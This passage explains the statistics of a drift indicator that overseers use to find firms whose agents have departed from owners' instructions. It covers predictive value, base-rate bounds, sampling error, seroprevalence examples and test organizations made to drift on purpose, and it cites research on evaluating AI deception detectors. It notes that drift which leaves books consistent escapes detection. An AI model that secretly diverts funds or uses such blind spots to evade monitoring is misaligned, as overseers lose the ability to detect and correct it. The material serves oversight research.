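Let $b$ be the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate. An alarm changes the odds that a firm has drifted as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{drifted} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

An alarm is evidence of drift only if $s$ is greater than $f$. If they are equal, as with the random indicator, an alarm doesn't change the odds. If $s$ is smaller, an alarm is evidence that the firm is faithful.

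Since $s$ can't exceed 100%, an alarm can multiply the odds of drift by at most $1/f$, which is 50 when $f$ is 2%, but the multiplier can be as low as zero. Suppose 2% of firms have drifted, so the odds before the check are 1 to 49. If the sensitivity is 60%, an alarm multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability of drift to 38%. If the sensitivity is 1%, an alarm halves the odds and lowers the probability to about 1%.

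Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the maximum of $s/f$ from 50 to 200. But if the overseers do this by raising the threshold, they may also lose sensitivity, so the actual ratio could rise or fall.

When a firm doesn't set off an alarm, the odds that it has drifted are multiplied by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, where $s$ is the indicator's sensitivity and $f$ is its false-alarm rate. At $f = 2\%$, this factor is between 0 and 1.02, so the absence of an alarm can barely raise the probability of drift, but it may not lower it much either. With a sensitivity of 60%, it would reduce a 2% probability of drift to 0.8%, while with a sensitivity of 2%, the probability would stay at 2%.

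A year of monthly checks without an alarm may be only slightly stronger evidence against drift than a single month without one, because a drifted firm's monthly results are probably correlated, like a faithful firm's. If the checks were independent, 12 in a row without an alarm would nearly rule out drift at 60% sensitivity.

### Predictive value when drift is rare

Suppose 4 of the 200 watched firms have drifted. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the other 196 set off about 4 false alarms per check. The number of correct alarms could be anything from 0 to 4.

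| Sensitivity | Expected correct alarms | Expected false alarms | Predictive value | Drifted firms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.9 | 0% | 4 |
| 25% | 1 | 3.9 | 20% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.9 | 34% | 2 |
| 100% | 4 | 3.9 | 51% | 0 |

When the indicator raises an alarm about a firm, the chance that the firm has drifted is at most about 50% and may be zero. A regulator could truthfully announce that the indicator is "98% accurate on faithful firms," but the firm's owner might reasonably take that to mean a 98% chance of drift.

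The maximum predictive value also depends on the base rate. With perfect sensitivity, it would be 20% if one of the 200 firms had drifted and 85% if 20 had. The minimum is 0% in both cases, because the overseers can't rule out that the indicator misses every drifted firm.

### What the alarm rate among the watched firms adds

The overseers have one more piece of information, the share of watched firms that set off alarms. Call it $q$. It combines correct and false alarms:

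$$q = bs + (1-b)f, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q - f = b\,(s - f).$$

If $q$ exceeds $f$, some firms must have drifted, and the indicator must flag drifted firms more often than faithful ones. But the equation fixes only the product of $b$ and $s - f$, so a few drifted firms that the indicator usually flags can produce the same alarm rate as many that it usually misses.

The fewest drifted firms that could explain the alarms is the number needed if the indicator catches every one. Setting $s = 1$ gives

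$$b \ge \frac{q-f}{1-f}.$$

The lowest possible sensitivity corresponds to the opposite extreme, in which every watched firm has drifted. Setting $b = 1$ gives

$$s \ge q.$$

The predictive value, $bs/q$, equals $1 - (1-b)f/q$. It is lowest when $b$ is lowest, so

$$\text{predictive value} \ge 1 - \frac{f(1-q)}{q(1-f)}.$$

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proves the bound on the base rate for any yes-or-no detector and uses it to derive a limit on the share of the detector's alarms that are false.

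Suppose $f$ is 2% and 20 of the 200 watched firms set off alarms, so $q$ is 10%. Then at least 8.2% of the firms have drifted, the sensitivity is at least 10%, and the predictive value is at least 81.6%. Even if all 200 firms were faithful, they would produce only about 4 false alarms, so most of the 20 alarms must be correct.

These combinations of base rate and sensitivity all fit the same 20 alarms:

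| Base rate | Sensitivity | Predictive value | Drifted firms missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 100% | 82% | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 82% | 4 |
| 20% | 42% | 84% | 23 |
| 40% | 22% | 88% | 62 |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 180 |

The predictive value stays between 82% and 100% throughout, so the regulator has good reason to investigate all 20 firms. But anywhere from 0 to 180 firms could have drifted without raising an alarm. If the regulator investigated the 20 firms, found drift in 17 and stopped there, it might miss more than 60 other drifted firms.

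*When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in medical tests. It simulates nine levels of disease, from 0.1% to 99.9% of a population, and finds that very different levels can produce similar shares of positive results. The gap between observed and true prevalence depends mostly on sensitivity when nearly everyone has the disease, but the false-positive rate matters more when almost nobody does. A regulator who expects little drift therefore needs to know $f$ precisely.

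Watching more firms would not remove the ambiguity. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the abnormal cases, the data generally can't put a useful upper limit on how common they are. In their words, "we can never be sure that there are no novelties", because at any sample size the abnormal cases may resemble normal ones too closely for the sample to reveal them.

### Alarm rates close to or below the false-alarm rate

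The lower limits depend heavily on $f$. If the false-alarm rate among faithful watched firms is really 8%, perhaps because they include more building contractors, 16 of the 20 alarms could be false. The minimum base rate would then fall from 8.2% to 2.2%, and the minimum predictive value from 82% to about 22%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarms would provide no evidence of drift.

If $q$ equals $f$, either no firm has drifted or the indicator flags drifted firms exactly as often as faithful ones. Suppose $f$ is 2% and 4 of the 200 firms set off alarms. All 200 firms might be faithful, or 100 of them might have drifted in a way that doesn't affect the report-record gap. We would expect 4 alarms in either case, so anyone who concludes that all the firms are faithful must be relying on an opinion about how common drift is or how well the indicator works.

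*When Bayes goes bad* notes that the share of positive tests always lies between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. An alarm rate $q$ below $f$ therefore means that the indicator flags drifted firms less often than faithful ones. If $q$ is 1% and $f$ really is 2%, the sensitivity can't exceed 1%. At least half of the watched firms must also have drifted, because faithful firms alone contribute $(1-b)f$ to the alarm rate.

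Few regulators would believe that. They would probably conclude that the 2% was too high for the watched firms, or that the low number of alarms was due to chance. Both explanations are plausible, but a regulator who accepts them when there are fewer alarms than expected should be just as willing to doubt $f$ when there are more.

### Adding sampling error

So far we have treated $q$ and $f$ as exact. In practice the overseers estimate both, so a cautious calculation uses the lower confidence limit for $q$ and the upper one for $f$. Blanchard and colleagues construct their limit on the base rate in this way. If each confidence limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, both are correct with at least 95% probability.

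If the 2% false-alarm rate comes from 2 alarms in a reference group of 100, its upper limit is 7.0%. The alarm rate among the watched firms, 20 out of 200, has a lower limit of 6.2%. Since 6.2% is below 7.0%, the calculation no longer shows that any firm has drifted, even though the watched firms set off alarms five times as often as the reference group.

Combining two separate limits is more cautious than necessary. If the two groups had the same alarm rate, there would be less than a 1% chance of so few of the 22 alarms coming from the reference group. A 95% interval for the difference between the rates starts at about 1.9 percentage points, which implies that at least 2% of the watched firms have drifted. That is still only a quarter of the 8.2% from the exact rates.

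A larger reference group helps a lot. With 10 alarms among 500 reference organizations, the estimated false-alarm rate is again 2%, but its upper limit is 3.6%. Even the more cautious calculation then gives a minimum base rate of 2.7% and a minimum predictive value of 43%.

Watching more firms can't compensate for a small reference group, because the error in $f$ affects every watched firm in the same way. Bates and colleagues show this with Fisher's combination test, a standard method that could pool the watched firms' p-values to test whether any of them has drifted. The p-values are correlated because they all use the same reference scores. By the paper's large-sample formula, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly report drift 17% of the time if there were twice as many watched firms as reference organizations, and this rate approaches 50% as the ratio grows. A stricter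 cutoff corrects the problem but makes real drift harder to detect.

Confidence limits also don't account for the possibility that the reference group differs from the watched firms. McConnell, Hickey and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Challenges and Uncertainties of Seroprevalence Studies for SARS-CoV-2*, warn that readers tend to assume an interval covers every reasonable source of uncertainty, although the sources it leaves out may be larger than those it includes. They cite a study of blood donors in Manaus, Brazil, which suggested that 76% of the city had been infected by October 2020. That should have made another wave extremely unlikely, but a large outbreak began in December. One possible explanation is that blood donors had been infected more often than other residents.

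### Two positive blood donors in Ho Chi Minh City

A study in Vietnam shows how little a small control group can reveal about a rare condition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Neutralizing Antibodies among Blood Donors*, tested 885 donors in Ho Chi Minh City for antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 between August and November 2020. Two (0.23%) were positive. To measure the test's specificity, the researchers tested 46 blood samples from 2017, and none were positive. They concluded that the two donors had probably had unrecorded infections.

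In *Insufficient Number of Controls for Low SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, a letter about the study, Fujitani and Harada (2022) point out that zero positives in 46 samples is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 7.7%. At that rate, the test would have produced about 68 false positives among the 885 donors. A rate of only 0.23% would be enough to explain both positives, and a test with that rate would still give no positives in 46 uninfected samples 90% of the time.

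They also compared the two groups directly with Fisher's exact test and found a p-value of 0.90. The p-value is this high because donors make up 885 of the 931 samples, so two positives scattered at random would both fall among donors 90% of the time.

The researchers calculated that they needed 761 donors to estimate a prevalence of about 1%, and aimed for 900 to allow for refusals and damaged samples. But the control group was far too small for such a low prevalence. Even if no control tested positive, they would have needed about 1,300 controls to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 0.23%. The interval for the share of positive donors extends down to 0.06%, and showing that the false-positive rate was below that would have taken about 5,000 controls.

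Both donors also remembered being ill one or two months before giving blood, one with a cough and sore throat and the other with fever and fatigue. These symptoms fit COVID-19 but also a common cold. Some colds come from related coronaviruses, and Fujitani and Harada suspect that antibodies to those viruses might have caused false positives. So the illnesses do little to distinguish between the two explanations.

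The strength of the antibody reactions is more useful. One donor's blood still blocked the virus when diluted 1 to 80, but the other's did so only at 1 to 10, the weakest dilution the researchers tested. According to the letter, another study found reactions at 1 to 20 and 1 to 10 in blood from people who had recovered from coronavirus colds. The weaker result therefore looks no different from a cross-reaction, while the stronger one is better evidence of a real infection.

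There could also have been more than two infections. Nguyen and colleagues describe their test as more specific but less sensitive, and note that these antibodies decline after about a month, so the test may have missed donors who had recovered earlier. Both positives could have been false alarms even if other donors had been infected.

Overseers who expect drift to be rare could easily make the same mistake. They might put most of their effort into watching hundreds of firms and assemble only a few dozen faithful ones for comparison. If they found two alarms among the watched firms, they would not know whether to worry.

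### Using lower thresholds to estimate how common drift is

Overseers can often get a better lower limit on the base rate by using a different threshold from the one that triggers alarms. Suppose 20% of the watched firms have drifted, though the overseers don't know this, and records contradict 15% of statements at drifted firms and 5% at faithful ones. An auditor checks 40 statements per firm.

| Contradictions needed to count a firm | Faithful firms counted | Watched firms counted | Minimum base rate | Standard error |
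|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.8% | 18.6% | 14.5% | 3.5 points |
| 3 or more | 32.3% | 44.9% | 18.6% | 7.7 points |
| 1 or more | 87.1% | 89.7% | 19.8% | 27 points |

As the threshold falls, fewer drifted firms score below it, so the minimum comes closer to the true 20%. The formula treats the indicator as if it caught every drifted firm, which is almost true at low thresholds. Nobody could investigate 45% of all firms, but the overseers can count the flagged firms without investigating them.

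The last column is for 200 watched firms and 100 reference organizations. At the lowest threshold, the estimate depends on the few firms with no contradictions, whose number can vary considerably by chance. Blanchard and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Their method searches for the threshold that gives the highest limit, and it widens the allowance for error to account for the search. With groups this small, a threshold of three contradictions is probably better than a threshold of one.

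The last row also suggests a way to estimate the base rate. If every drifted firm had at least one contradiction, all the firms without any would be faithful. In the example, 12.9% of faithful firms and 10.3% of watched firms have no contradictions. Dividing 10.3 by 12.9 gives an estimate that about 80% of watched firms are faithful and 20% have drifted. The overseers could then put the 20% into the equation for $q$ and calculate a sensitivity of 74% at five contradictions, without any confirmed cases of drift.

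*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes a general version of this assumption, called irreducibility. Here it means that no share of the drifted firms has exactly the same score distribution as the faithful firms. Without an assumption like this, several base rates fit the data equally well.

Suppose instead that half of the drifted firms keep books as consistent as those of faithful firms. The method would then count only the other half and give the same answers as before, a base rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 74%, although the true base rate would be 40% and the true sensitivity 39%. The assumption therefore rules out by definition drift that leaves the books consistent, which is the kind overseers should worry about most.

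### Learning an indicator from the watched firms

The watched firms can also help to design a better indicator. Earlier, the best test required knowing how drifted firms behave. Blanchard and colleagues show that a sample containing both kinds of firm can take the place of that knowledge. Let $h_0(x)$, $h_1(x)$ and $h_W(x)$ be the probability densities of an observation $x$ at faithful, drifted and watched firms. Since the watched firms are a mixture of the other two groups,

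$$\frac{h_W(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-b) + b\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

If some firms have drifted, the left side rises with the likelihood ratio on the right. So an indicator that best separates watched firms from reference organizations also best separates drifted firms from faithful ones. The overseers can train it without knowing which firms have drifted or how many.

The method relies on comparing many organizations. A single drifted firm with an ordinary score looks faithful, but if that score is far more common among watched firms than among reference organizations, the excess shows that something is different about the watched firms.

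The researchers tested the method on 18 standard data sets, treating one class in each as normal and the other as abnormal. They measured how often a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing would achieve 50%. On a small diabetes data set, a conventional detector that learns only from normal cases and flags unusual ones scored 74%. The new method scored 78% when half the unlabeled cases were abnormal, 68% when a fifth were, 61% when a tenth were and 49% when none were. If only a few of 200 watched firms have drifted, the conventional detector may well do better.

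A worse problem for drift is that the method finds any difference between the watched firms and the reference organizations, whatever its cause. It will learn to flag contractors if the watched firms include more of them, or AI-written reports if the reference group is human-run. It therefore makes sense only when the overseers have drawn the reference group from the same population as the watched firms.

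Even then, the overseers wouldn't know the sensitivity. They would know they had the best way to rank firms, but not how many of the drifted firms were near the top.

### Assuming a range for the sensitivity

Overseers may be willing to assume a range for the sensitivity, and if they state it, anyone can dispute it. If $q$ is 10%, $f$ is 2% and the sensitivity is between 30% and 90%, then between 9% and 29% of the watched firms have drifted, or 18 to 57 of the 200.

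*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) takes this approach to early COVID-19 data. It argues for limiting a test's sensitivity rather than its predictive value, because assuming a range for the predictive value can amount to assuming a range for prevalence, the quantity being estimated. Even early in the pandemic, its fairly weak assumptions were enough to rule out that the infection was no deadlier than flu.

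For an antibody test, researchers can base the limits on samples from people with confirmed infections. Overseers have nothing comparable, so the 30% would be a judgement about how drifted firms behave. Repeating the calculation with a much lower figure would be wise. If the sensitivity could be as low as 12%, for example, the base rate could be as high as 80%.

They can narrow the range somewhat if they have evidence that links $s$ and $f$. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that when researchers judge a test against an imperfect standard, only certain pairs of error rates fit the data, and that ignoring this restriction makes the range for prevalence wider than necessary.

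A contaminated reference group creates such a link. In the earlier example with 5% contamination, a measured rate of 4.9% meant a true false-alarm rate of 0.4% if the sensitivity was 90%, and 4.1% if it was 20%. With $q$ at 10%, these pairs give a base rate between 11% and 37%. Treating the two rates as unrelated would allow a sensitivity of 20% to be paired with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and would widen the range to 7% to 49%.

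### Organizations made to drift on purpose

Overseers could also build test organizations, direct their agents to depart from the owners' instructions, and count how many of these organizations the indicator catches. This would measure its sensitivity to the kinds of drift they built in. An indicator that caught 90% of firms whose agents secretly diverted money might still catch none whose agents had slowly reinterpreted their mandate. Nobody knows what share of real drift is secret diversion, but if it were 30%, the indicator's overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, depending on how much of the other drift it caught.

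Researchers who try to detect deception by AI models have a similar difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, for instance, may be repeating a learned response without trying to make Alice believe anything. They consider specially trained models promising but insufficient alone, because establishing what such a model believes and intends is as hard as it is for an ordinary model.

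Drift doesn't depend on intent, so labelling a test firm is easier. But its agents depart from the owners' instructions because someone told them to, and may do so more crudely than agents that drifted over two years of ordinary business. The test is probably most useful when the indicator fails it, since an indicator that can't detect crude drift introduced by people who knew what it measures is unlikely to do better with unplanned drift.
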